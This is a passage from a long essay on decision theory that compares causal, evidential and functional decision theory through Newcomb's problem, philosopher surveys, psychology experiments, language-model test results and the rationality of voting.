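Voting theorists have proved that no voting rule satisfies every desirable condition, and Briggs argues that the same is true of decision rules. The result covers EDT, CDT and Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which compares each act's outcome with a standard set by the alternatives in the same state. Briggs thinks each of the three seems to give the wrong answer in some case where the other two seem to give the right one.

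Some commenters on *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, a LessWrong post about Briggs's article, objected that some voting paradoxes disappear if votes show how strongly voters prefer an option, as expected utilities do. Another reader replied that the proof needs only the order in which a theory ranks the options, so it still applies to theories that use more information. A second objection was that the result doesn't distinguish CDT from "evil CDT", which always recommends the worst option. That is true, but Briggs aimed to show that no theory is perfect, and some could still be much better than others. If the proof is right, every theory has a counterexample, so a single counterexample can't refute one, and we would have to decide which failures are worse.

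Briggs also argues that most decisions are like elections in which all the voters have the same preferences. For example, you will have the same beliefs about the weather after deciding whether to take an umbrella, whichever you choose, so every plausible rule gives the same advice.

### The act, the disposition and the machine

Some of the disagreement may arise because people are answering different questions. It is one thing to ask which act is best now, and another to ask which disposition it would be best to have or which algorithm it would be best to build into a machine. EDT and CDT agree about some of these questions even in Newcomb's problem:

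| Question | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| What should you do once the prediction is made? | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| What should you become disposed to do before the predictor examines you? | Take one box | Take one box |
| What should you program a machine to do if the predictor will examine it later? | Take one box | Take one box |
| What should you program it to do if she has already predicted your design? | Take both boxes | Take one box |

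A causalist can therefore build a one-boxing machine without giving up CDT. MacAskill suspects that advocates of FDT are mostly looking for the best procedure to follow, in which case FDT doesn't directly compete with theories of which act is rational. But the last row shows that the same dispute arises over which machine to build, because choosing the program is itself a Newcomb problem once the predictor has foreseen the design.

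*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* uses an example to separate dispositions from acts. Suppose someone rewards you whenever you honestly believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. You would benefit from being bad at logic, but the arguments would still be fallacious. Similarly, a predictor might reward people for being disposed to one-box without making it rational to take one box.

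Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, rejects this separation. He thinks philosophers usually begin with principles that seem obvious, such as choosing what is best at the moment of decision, and only later ask how well people who follow them do. He would instead start from success and count a way of deciding as rational if it reliably produces what a person values, given her beliefs. On his view, one should follow the plan that was best at the beginning, even after seeing what is in the boxes. He also predicts that, given enough time and varied circumstances, people will come to adopt such norms, because those who don't will keep suffering for it.

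That prediction might well come true where good predictors are common. But it wouldn't show that the norms are correct, since people would also adopt bad logic if fallacies were rewarded enough. Greene could answer that logic aims at truth, whereas practical reasoning aims at getting what one values. But a causalist shares the practical aim and thinks that taking both boxes serves it. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni 2024) argues more generally that "winning" gives very little guidance without further principles. In Newcomb's problem, one would at least need a principle about whether to compare a two-boxer with other people or with what she would have had if she had left the $1,000.

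### Whether there is one right answer

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, tries to resolve the dispute by changing how we think about causation. He starts from Lewis's view that we should normally match our credences to the known chances, and so be 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads. But Lewis allowed that someone with a reliable crystal ball should trust the ball instead. Price argues that this fits badly with taking both boxes when the predictor is almost magically good. He proposes that beliefs about what causes what should, by definition, guide the conditional credences that EDT uses. In the most supernatural Newcomb problems, causation is then strange, and one should take one box. In more realistic cases, evidentialists should act as causalists do.

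Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick, on the grounds that relabelling a connection as causal can't make a foolish act wise. The objection has some force, because a two-boxer can accept Price's use of the word "causation" and still ask whether leaving the $1,000 would do anything to put a million in the box. His proposal also still requires judging when a predictor is good enough to count as supernatural, though he offers a criterion.

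"Decision-Theoretic Pluralism" (Bales 2018) discusses the view that more than one decision theory can be correct. One way to develop this view is to say that "rational" has several legitimate meanings, so that taking both boxes is rational in the causal sense and taking one is rational in the evidential sense. This would explain why able people who agree on all the facts still disagree. But someone facing the boxes still has to choose, and learning that each act is rational in its own sense doesn't help her. A pluralist could say instead that both acts are permissible, but neither side believes this, because causal theorists think taking one box gives up $1,000 and evidential theorists think taking both almost certainly gives up a million. If both acts were permissible, she might also pay to become a one-boxer before the prediction and then take both boxes, so a pluralist would need some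 rule about switching between theories.

A more radical view is that no fact settles which theory is correct. On one version, calling an act rational expresses a commitment to a way of choosing and doesn't describe anything that could be true or false. We would expect every neutral test to fail if this view were right, but also if one theory were correct and people disagreed about basic premises, as they do in many other parts of philosophy. The failure of these tests is therefore only weak evidence that no fact settles the matter.

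The radical view also risks ruling out judgments that are not in dispute. If there were no facts about rational choice, the student who argued herself out of studying for an exam would have made no mistake, and evil CDT would be no worse than the other theories. A narrower view avoids this. Perhaps our idea of a rational choice combines having good effects with being a good sign, and does not definitely apply when one option has better effects and another is a better sign, much as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. That would keep the ordinary verdicts and give up only the disputed ones. The objection is that the stakes in a disputed case can be enormous, and a person choosing between a sure $1,000 and a probable million is unlikely to feel that she is facing a borderline case of a vague word.

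## What specialists believe and how much their views show

When no neutral test can settle a dispute, an outsider might defer to the people who have studied it longest. Most academic decision theorists favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while other philosophers are much more evenly split. How much weight the specialists' majority deserves depends on why they differ from everyone else.

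### The PhilPapers surveys

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their profession in 2009 and again in 2020. In 2020 they invited 7,685 people who either taught in philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries or worked elsewhere and published in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. On Newcomb's problem, respondents could accept or lean towards taking one box or two, or give another answer, such as that they were undecided.

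In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31% of the 1,071 respondents who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% towards two, and 31% gave some other answer. The remaining 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks the answers down by field. Among the 48 respondents who specialise in decision theory, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two, which is about 10 people against 35. Without them, the gap among philosophers narrows but doesn't close:

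| Group (2020) | People | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers who answered | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Everyone else | 1,023 | 32% | 37% |

Most of the philosophers invited never took part, so the 48 were not a random sample of decision theorists. Even if they had been, the true share of two-boxers could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 83%.

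Support for one-boxing and two-boxing hardly changed between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. To compare them, PhilPeople matches similar departments and counts only people who endorsed a single answer. On that basis, one-boxing went from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxing from 31.4% to 31.2%. Both answers seem to have gained support if the 2020 results are compared with the published 2009 figures of 21% for one box and 31% for two, but those figures aren't directly comparable. The 2009 survey covered 931 philosophers at 99 mostly high-ranking departments, its percentages included people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem, and it gave respondents few ways to endorse a combination of views. Two-boxing did become more common among decision theorists in the matched departments, but that compares 31 people with 22, so a few retirements could account for the change.

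### What people outside philosophy answer

Most early studies of non-philosophers found large majorities for one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews them and adds two experiments, the second of which reversed the result.

| Study | People | One box |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
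| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, second experiment | 92 | 34% |

The 1974 figure comes from a larger count of replies than the 148 letters Nozick discussed. The readers who replied chose to write in, and they had just read an argument for each side. The 1979 participants may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule this out by making the predictor a computer program that drew on an existing database, and 26 of their 40 participants still took one box.

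In both newer experiments, American participants recruited online imagined being on a game show where they can take or refuse $1,000 from the host. Before the show, a machine predicted their choice, and the show paid $1 million into their bank account if the machine expected them to refuse. The machine has made 2 million predictions and has never been wrong. Refusing is therefore one-boxing. In the first experiment 84 of 99 people refused, and in the second only 31 of 92 did.

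The researchers had changed three things. They added a sentence explaining that the machine gathers its information before the show, asked participants to work out the payoffs when the machine is wrong as well as when it is right, and recruited through a different website. They suspect that the payoff questions mattered most, because the 1992 study had included a similar explanation without producing a majority for two boxes. They think people tend to treat a very strong correlation as if it were causal, and that thinking about wrong predictions stops them from doing so.

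That is plausible, but an evidentialist could say that the questions drew attention to outcomes that almost never happen. The researchers also excluded 71% of participants in each experiment, mostly or wholly for failing checks on attention and understanding. Harder questions may have left different kinds of people in the second sample. Since all three changes came at once, the experiments can't separate these explanations. They do show that findings about what ordinary people think of Newcomb's problem depend heavily on how researchers ask.

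### Why a choice of boxes doesn't reveal a theory

If people take one box because they half-believe that their choice affects the money, CDT may agree with them. Let c be a person's credence that her choice really does determine whether the million is there. If it does, one-boxing gains her $999,000, and if it doesn't, one-boxing costs her $1,000. CDT then favours one box when

c × $999,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

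which simplifies to c > 0.001. The philosopher Dilip Ninan has argued along these lines that the appeal of one-boxing is no sign of sympathy for EDT. He adds that people don't feel the same pull in medical cases with the same structure, such as the smoking lesion.

Two-boxing doesn't show that someone has accepted CDT either. Causalists usually say that you should take both boxes but be glad to learn that you had taken one, since that would mean you were probably rich. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up the next day with no memory of their choice. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would prefer to learn that they had taken the $1,000. So these participants made the choice causalists recommend, but without the distinction causalists use to defend it, between what you should do and what you should be glad to learn you did.

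Philosophers know the theories better, but their answers are ambiguous too. Eells defended taking both boxes on evidential grounds, and Wolfgang Spohn, a causal theorist, has argued that causalists should take one. The 35 or so decision theorists who favour two boxes may also disagree about Death in Damascus, the Psychopath Button and the bet on the laws of nature. A majority for two-boxing is therefore stronger evidence for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem than for any particular version of CDT.

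### What language models answer

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions for testing how language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers. One of these might ask what EDT recommends in a given case. Another 130 questions are about attitudes and have no correct answer. They might ask what the model itself would do. The study found that models that scored higher on the first kind of question, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box.

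That pattern has continued as models have improved. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly answers 98% of the questions that have correct answers, so its preferences are unlikely to come from misunderstanding what the theories recommend. When researchers asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory was correct, each chose FDT all 100 times.

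Models don't always apply a theory consistently, though. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026 in which seven leading models all took one box. Only two switched to taking both when the possible prize in the opaque box fell from $1 million to $1,001. DeepSeek, one of the two, assumed a predictor who is right 99% of the time and calculated that one-boxing was worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. Grok reached the same figures and still took one box. At those odds CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both, and EDT would favour one box only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok had probably carried over the usual answer to the $1 million version, though the post suggests that its answer was more principled than DeepSeek's.

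A larger experiment, reported in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), gave models a choice instead of a philosophical question. Nine models played the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was. Six never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching at scores of roughly 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%, where the evidential argument for cooperating is strongest. With ten trials per score, small differences mean little, but the differences here are large. Some models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

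These results show what models answer, but they don't settle which theory is true. The trend towards one-boxing among more capable models could come from better reasoning, but it could equally come from training text written by one-boxers, or from human raters who reward cooperative-sounding replies. More capable models are also right more often about mathematics, but we know that because we can check the answers, which we can't do here.

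Training can change these opinions without providing any argument. In one experiment, researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. They rewarded each answer according to how its score against the other answers in its group compared with the group's average. Against any given mixture of answers, defecting earns more points than cooperating, so the training steadily favoured defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT was correct. It had learned what scored well under that rule, which gives no one else a reason to accept CDT.

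### How much the specialists' majority should count

Human specialists have also learned from a shared body of material, so their opinions may not be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each decision theorist has a 60% chance of being right about Newcomb's problem and that each judges independently. Every vote for two-boxing multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every vote for one-boxing divides them by 1.5. A result of 35 to 10 multiplies the odds by 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000, which would practically settle the question. Suppose instead that, because of common teachers and reading, the lead of 25 votes provides only as much evidence as three independent votes. The odds then rise by a factor of about 3.4, which would take someone who began at 50% to a credence of 77% in two-boxing.

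Nobody knows how reliable decision theorists are. We can estimate the reliability of experts in medicine or weather forecasting by checking their predictions, but decision theorists have no comparable record because they disagree about what would count as success.

There is still some reason to give specialists' views extra weight, since specialists are much less likely than the public to misread the problem and know the best arguments on both sides. Among philosophers who picked a side, 23% of decision theorists favoured one box, compared with 46% of the rest. We would expect this gap if study usually moves people towards two-boxing, but also if people who already find causal reasoning natural are more likely to enter the field, or if teachers and referees encourage it once they are there.

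A majority among specialists can be misleading. In the survey, 78% of philosophers of religion who picked a side favoured theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Few atheists would take this as strong evidence that God exists, since religious people have an obvious reason to study religion. Selection is probably weaker in decision theory, because hardly anyone chooses a career because of their view on Newcomb's problem. Shared training is a more serious worry. Readers of LessWrong, where much of the work on UDT and FDT first appeared, have favoured one-boxing by very large majorities in the forum's own surveys, but they are also self-selected and read one another's work. Decision theorists and LessWrong readers have both thought hard about the problem and reached opposite majorities, so neither majority is enough evidence to settle it.

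Someone with no view on the matter seems to have some reason to lean slightly towards two-boxing, and less reason to lean towards CDT as a whole. She has no reason to treat the question as settled when about a fifth of the specialists favour one-boxing.

### Theories nobody has thought of yet

Surveys can only measure opinions about theories that respondents have heard of. Philosophers had worked out causal decision theory by the end of the 1970s, but UDT did not appear until 2009, forty years after Nozick published Newcomb's problem. UDT had partial forerunners in David Gauthier's work of 1986 and Edward McClennen's of 1990, which *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* mentions among other routes to one-boxing. Even those came well after the debate had settled into a contest between two theories.

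In 1980, a careful person might have divided her credence equally between CDT and EDT. If someone had described counterfactual mugging to her, she would have noticed that both theories recommend refusing to pay once the coin has landed tails, so refusing would have looked like a robust conclusion. But UDT, a later theory, recommends paying. If she had been certain that she should refuse, her mistake would have been to assume that her list of theories was complete.

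The present list may be incomplete in the same way. New approaches are still appearing. Aryal and colleagues, for example, describe infra-Bayesian agents that choose whole policies, and hold that causal and evidential theories both misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. One late addition to the list is weak evidence that many more will follow, but it would still be sensible to reserve some credence for theories that nobody has proposed. There is no principled way to decide how much, and reserving it doesn't tell anyone what an unknown theory would recommend.

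The argument would prove too much if it made every practical judgement doubtful. People who disagree about acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can never affect or contact each other) have compared decision theory with ethics, where we can know that some acts are wrong without a finished theory. We can condemn torture for fun without choosing between Kant and Mill, and we would reject a new theory that approved of it.

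The PhilPapers survey gives this comparison some support. According to PhilPeople, 32% of philosophers favour deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; 31% favour consequentialism, which judges them by their results; and 37% favour virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Some chose more than one. Despite this split, 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and only 13% would not. 77% would refuse to enter a machine that would give them any experiences they liked.

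Decision theory also has some secure verdicts. The student who argued herself out of studying made a mistake, and no future theory is likely to show otherwise. The reply works less well for disputed cases. Someone who finds it obvious that a program should send money to its exact copy can insist that any acceptable theory must agree, but a causalist who understands the case doesn't find it obvious. Even strong reactions to a story can depend on which cases people have already considered. The share of philosophers willing to divert the trolley differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether they had already considered pushing a man off a bridge to stop it.

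## How a conclusion inherits doubt about its decision theory

A practical argument can be free of logical mistakes and still leave its conclusion in doubt, because one of its premises is a disputed decision theory. Here is a short argument about Newcomb's problem:

1. Given that you take only the opaque box, you can expect $990,000, and given that you take both, you can expect $11,000.
2. You should choose the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best.
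3. So you should take only the opaque box.

The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion is too. But to establish the conclusion, we also need good enough reason to accept the premises. A causalist accepts the first, which is arithmetic, but rejects the second, which is EDT. So the argument establishes only that if EDT is right, you should take just the opaque box. Causalists can agree with that, since they don't dispute what EDT recommends.

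People often state the first line and skip to the third. This makes the decision theory easy to overlook, and a reader who checks the arithmetic may think she has checked the whole argument.

### The credence a conclusion deserves

Let C be the claim that one ought to do a certain thing, and let T stand for each decision theory in turn. Then

cr(C) = sum of cr(T) × cr(C | T).

Here cr(T) is one's credence that T is the right theory, and cr(C | T) is one's credence in C given that T is right. The second can be below 1 because one may be unsure of the facts or of how T applies to them. The formula follows from the ordinary laws of probability, so both sides can use it. It requires that the theories exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so the list needs a catch-all entry for theories not named on it.

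The credences in this table are only illustrative:

| Theory | Credence in the theory | Credence in C if the theory is right | Contribution to cr(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| EDT | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Logical theories | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Theories not listed | 0.1 | unknown | 0 to 0.1 |

The three known contributions add up to 0.28. The total stays at 0.28 if every unlisted theory rejects C, and rises to 0.38 if they all support it. So the credence in C should be between 0.28 and 0.38.

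Someone who found EDT more convincing might move 0.2 of her credence from CDT to EDT. Her credence in C would then rise by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.17, to between 0.45 and 0.55. The rise is this large because C has a credence of 0.9 on EDT and only 0.05 on CDT. If C had a credence of 0.9 on every listed theory, moving credence between them would not change her credence in C.

### Testing an argument for dependence

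We can often find out whether a conclusion depends on a decision theory without assigning any credences:

1. Find the step where the argument goes from facts and values to a choice of act.
2. Repeat that step under each rival theory, with the same facts and values.
3. If the same act comes out best every time, call the conclusion robust. Otherwise, call it theory-dependent.

The first step takes care, because a phrase such as "people like me" or "if everyone thought that way" may hide the choice of act. In the second step, we can easily change the probabilities by mistake when we change the theory. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a paper on whether individuals should contribute to large joint efforts, distinguishes three kinds of probability: objective probabilities, probabilities given the evidence available to the chooser, and the chooser's own credences. If we use her credences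 for EDT and objective probabilities for CDT, the theories may seem to disagree when only the inputs differ.

When the test shows that a conclusion is theory-dependent, one mistake is to treat the conditional as the conclusion. With the credences above, someone who has worked out what EDT recommends can be 90% confident that if EDT is right, C holds. If she forgets that condition, she will be 90% confident in C itself, which deserves a credence of at most 38%. This happens easily in a long argument where the decision theory is mentioned only once, near the beginning.

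It is also a mistake to treat an unestablished conclusion as false. Finding a disputed premise removes only the certainty that the argument seemed to provide, and a credence of about 0.3 is still well above zero. Another argument that holds under every theory may also support the same conclusion. The formula doesn't determine whether it can be reasonable to act on a theory one thinks unlikely.

### Whether to vote

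Voting is a good case for the test because the stakes are ordinary and it involves no predictor. Suppose a voter values her candidate's victory at $100,000. Voting would cost her $10 in time and trouble, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. On CDT, the expected benefit of voting is $100,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or one cent, so she should stay at home.

Now suppose her voting indicates 5,000 more votes from like-minded people, net of any extra votes for the other side. If 5,000 is small compared with her uncertainty about the margin, that many votes are about 5,000 times as likely as one vote to change the winner. Under EDT, the benefit of voting is then about 5,000 × $0.01 = $50, so she should vote.

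*Rationality of voting in elections*, an article on logical decision theory, gives an example in which Kodos beats Kang by 50,833 votes to 50,220. One more vote for Kang would not have changed the result, but 614 more would have elected him. Causalists ask what the single vote would have done, while evidentialists ask how many other votes it would have been evidence of.

Logical theories give a similar result to EDT, but for a different reason. People often object to staying at home by saying that if everyone thought like that, nobody would vote. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) defends this common-sense objection. When a follower of FDT imagines voting, she imagines that voters who decide as she does vote too. If N votes for her candidate depend on her decision procedure, again net of votes for opponents, the benefit is N × $0.01.

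| Theory | Votes she takes into account | Benefit | Advice at a cost of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her own | $0.01 | Stay at home |
| EDT | Her own and about 5,000 others that it indicates | About $50 | Vote |
| Logical theories | All N that depend on the same procedure | N × $0.01 | Vote if N is above 1,000 |

So the conclusion that she ought to vote depends on which decision theory one uses. Neal thinks CDT's advice is correct here, given the assumptions philosophers usually make about voting, but he adds that those assumptions rule out most people's actual motives.

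Other motives can make voting robust. Political scientists often write the condition for voting as pB + D > C, where p is the chance of deciding the election, B the value of winning, C the cost, and D whatever the voter gains from the act itself, such as the satisfaction of having done her duty. With the figures above, CDT recommends voting if D is more than $9.99. Concern for others can have the same effect. If she thinks the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, and cares about them all equally, a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election is worth $10,000 to her, and every theory in the table recommends voting.

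*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* raises a problem for this appeal to large stakes. A forecast for New Jersey gives Daisy, the better candidate, between 56% and 64% of the vote and more than a 99% chance of winning. A single vote there is so unlikely to change the result that even enormous stakes may not justify casting it. EDT might still favour voting, because a New Jersey voter's decision can be evidence about what like-minded people in closely fought states will do. The paper treats the dispute between EDT and CDT as unsettled and examines what follows for such voters if EDT is right.

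### How many votes one vote indicates

In the voting example, EDT's advice depends on the figure of 5,000, which is much harder to check than the chance of deciding an election. A commenter on *Rationality of voting in elections* thinks that a few tens of hours of research would give a usable estimate of the causal benefit, but that estimating how strongly a person's decision correlates with other people's is practically hopeless. We can at least work out what would have to be true for the figure to be right.

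Suppose that 5 million people support the same candidate as our voter, for much the same reasons. If learning that she votes, instead of staying at home, should raise her credence that each of them votes by 0.1 percentage points, her vote indicates 5,000 more of theirs. Voting is worthwhile at about 1,000 votes, so a rise of 0.02 points would be enough. That sounds easy to reach, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assumes far more in a similar exercise, where the voter expects 1–2% of her candidate's supporters to reach the same decision as she does for the same reasons. That would be 50,000 to 100,000 of the 5 million.

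However, her own choice gives her less evidence if she already knows how others like her are choosing, and EDT counts only the evidence her choice adds. In a simple model, she starts out thinking that every turnout rate among the 5 million is equally likely, and then learns how n of them have decided. The turnout rate she expects among the rest is then higher if she votes than if she abstains by 1/(n + 3), which shrinks quickly as n grows.

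| Similar people whose decisions she knows | Extra votes her own vote indicates | Evidential benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 50,000 | $500 |
| 997 | 5,000 | $50 |
| 4,997 | 1,000 | $10 |
| 9,997 | 500 | $5 |

On this model, the figure of 5,000 is right for someone who knows roughly as much as she could learn from a poll of a thousand similar people. If she knew the decisions of ten thousand, EDT would recommend staying home. *Rationality of voting in elections* makes the same point without numbers. By election day, a voter has seen turnout statistics and perhaps heard friends say that they have voted, so EDT probably gives a much lower estimate than logical theories do. The model may exaggerate the effect of old statistics, since turnout changes from one election to the next for reasons that affect many people at once. A voter's choice this year can be evidence about those reasons even if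 she knows exactly how many people voted last time.

Some of those reasons affect both sides. If she votes because the weather is good or because she thinks citizens have a duty to vote, her decision is also evidence that the other candidate's supporters will vote. Suppose it indicates 5,000 more votes for her candidate and 4,500 more for the other. The net gain is 500 votes, worth $5, so she should stay at home. The evidential argument succeeds only if her decision is evidence of something that motivates her own side more than the other, such as enthusiasm for the candidate.

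The $50 figure also assumes that she counts only her own $10 cost. An impartial voter would also count the $50,000 in costs to the 5,000 others. If she still valued victory at $100,000 in total, benefit and cost would both be about 5,000 times as large as on CDT, so voting would be no more worthwhile than it is on CDT. EDT therefore helps the argument for voting most when the voter cares about her own costs but not other people's. *Rationality of voting in elections* likewise describes followers of logical theories as weighing the costs to the whole group of similar voters against the consequences of all of them voting.

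Logical theories raise another question about who belongs to the group. It might include everyone who reasons about voting in roughly the same way, or only people who also choose candidates on the same basis. If it included only people who have heard of logical decision theory, it would be too small to matter. The article suggests that this limit may be too strict, because perhaps learning the theory only removes an objection to voting, and the person then decides as ordinary voters do. There is no settled way to answer such questions when many people reason similarly but no two reason identically, so one can't simply use the 5,000 from the evidential calculation as N.

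These doubts affect the credence formula through cr(C | T). In this example, to be 90% confident that she ought to vote if EDT is right, she must be 90% confident that her vote indicates at least about 1,000 others, net of opponents. Suppose that after thinking about polls and opponents, she lowers cr(C | T) from 0.9 to 0.4 for EDT and from 0.7 to 0.3 for the logical theories. If her credences in the theories themselves stay the same, her credence that she ought to vote falls to between 0.14 and 0.24, and EDT and the logical theories give the conclusion less than half the support they did before.

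### Quattrone and Tversky's experiments

People who have never heard of EDT seem to find its reasoning attractive. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes but don't cause them.

In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. The researchers then told them that people have one of two types of heart, and showed them charts linking one type to a longer life. Some students heard that people with the better heart tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, while others heard that they tolerate it for less time. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the students put their arms back in the water. Most held out for more or less time than before, depending on which they had been told was a sign of the better heart, although nothing they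 did in the water could change the type they had.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 315 undergraduates whether they would vote in an imaginary election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes, the election had two parties with 4 million supporters each, plus 4 million independents. Some students read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win. A single vote had the same causal effect in both cases, but more students said they would vote in the second.

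We would expect this pattern if the students followed EDT. If both parties always turn out equally, a supporter's decision to vote indicates as many extra votes against her party as for it. If turnout can differ between the parties, her decision may indicate more extra votes for her party than against it. But the students may not have been reasoning as evidentialists. According to Wikisum, those in the second group were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. CDT also tells someone to vote if she believes that her vote will bring out thousands of others, so the experiment may have detected a false belief about causes, hence the name "voter's illusion". The experiment also recorded only what students said they would do in an imaginary election, and saying that one would vote takes no effort.

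The cold-water result doesn't clearly support EDT either. If a student knows that she is keeping her arm in the water to get a good result, the extra seconds are little evidence about her heart, and EDT gives her no reason to endure them. The tickle defence relies on the same kind of self-knowledge. Stanford University News Service reported that most of the students denied trying to change their times, and that the few who admitted it had less confidence in the diagnosis. Tversky explained that people have to hide the attempt from themselves before they can conclude that they are healthier. So the behaviour may be a mistake according to EDT as well as CDT, since a student who understood what she was doing would have gained no evidence from it.

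Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about what the students believed. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them sincerely believed they were not trying to change their times, but unconsciously believed they were. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, replies that the results have a simpler explanation, in which the students believed a change in their times would be good news and wanted that news. This desire could have led them to hold out for longer or shorter without believing, at any level, that they were doing so on purpose.

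Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, offer a mathematical model of such behaviour. A person chooses the number of seconds x that gives the highest total of

utility of x seconds in the water + λ × expected value of the news that x gives about her heart.

The value of the news is the relief or anxiety she would feel on learning whether her heart is healthy, and λ is the weight she gives that feeling. If λ is zero, she considers only the discomfort. A causalist can accept this model as a description and even recommend the behaviour, because holding out does cause the relief, although it doesn't make her heart healthy. The same change in how long a person holds out could therefore come from wanting to be healthy or from wanting to feel reassured.

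Even if the experiments had shown that people follow EDT, they wouldn't have shown that people ought to. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher who organised a Stanford colloquium where Tversky discussed the study, rejected the idea that the students were deceiving themselves. He thought acting to produce future benefits and acting to obtain a sign of one's good fortune are both forms of rationality. He may be right, but the students' behaviour can't settle that, because a causalist would also predict that people often act this way, and would call it a mistake.

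### How rare real cases are

If decision theories hardly ever conflict outside philosophers' examples, then hardly any practical conclusions inherit doubt from those conflicts. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends the strongest form of the claim that such conflicts are rare. According to Gallow in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez holds that in realistic cases a chooser can get all the readily available information about the hidden state before she acts. EDT and CDT then agree, as in the tickle defence. Bermúdez has challenged opponents to describe a complete problem in which a rational person has good reason for the conditional credences that would make the theories conflict.

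Neal's answer to that challenge is his predictor who sorts people into categories. But he finds less conflict than usual between CDT and EDT when the predictor is nearly perfect. He argues that only a predictor who simulated the chooser's thoughts could be that accurate. If such a simulation would be conscious, the chooser can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, he thinks CDT then recommends taking one box, as EDT does.

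*Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, makes the more moderate claim that cases where the rules disagree are rare, and that people can often deal with them by changing some other part of the description instead of deciding which rule is right. For example, a voter who includes the satisfaction of doing her duty may find that every theory recommends voting. But if she doesn't really have that motive and adds it just to get the answer she wanted, she has changed the problem without solving it.

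Other writers think such cases are common. The political scientist Robert Grafstein titled an article "Newcomb's Problem is Everyone's Problem", and the University of Georgia's *Philosophical Thought Experiment Sheds Light on Why Some Choose to Vote* describes voting as one of many applications of Newcomb's problem in social science. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* suggests that FDT may be relevant to nearly all human decisions, because people can partly read one another's intentions and tend to decide alike. *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, a LessWrong post, defends a similar view, but a commenter there objects that it goes too far. Being readable at one moment doesn't make every later choice predictable. If Parfit's hitchhiker reaches town and hears a new argument for not paying his driver, he could act on it even though it hadn't affected his expression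 when she judged him in the desert.

Schwarz argues in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that the chooser needs only to believe that someone has predicted her choice. He describes an experiment that might produce this belief. You swallow a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes, and are then told that you faced the same two boxes yesterday, also after taking the pill. If you took only the opaque box yesterday, it now contains $1,000 for your favourite charity. If you took both, it is empty. You have watched the experimenter correctly forecast many other people's choices this way, though they could be paid actors. Schwarz thinks many people would be more than 80% confident that the story was true, and at that level of confidence EDT and CDT differ on what they should do.

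Religious belief may already have put many people in such a position, whether or not the theology is true. Calvinists held that God had chosen who would be saved before they did anything to deserve it, and that good conduct was a sign of having been chosen. A believer who resists temptation gains evidence of salvation without affecting it. According to the Stanford report, Tversky and Quattrone argued in 1985 that a Calvinist could be even more motivated to behave well than a Catholic, because a single sin might be enough to show that he wasn't chosen.

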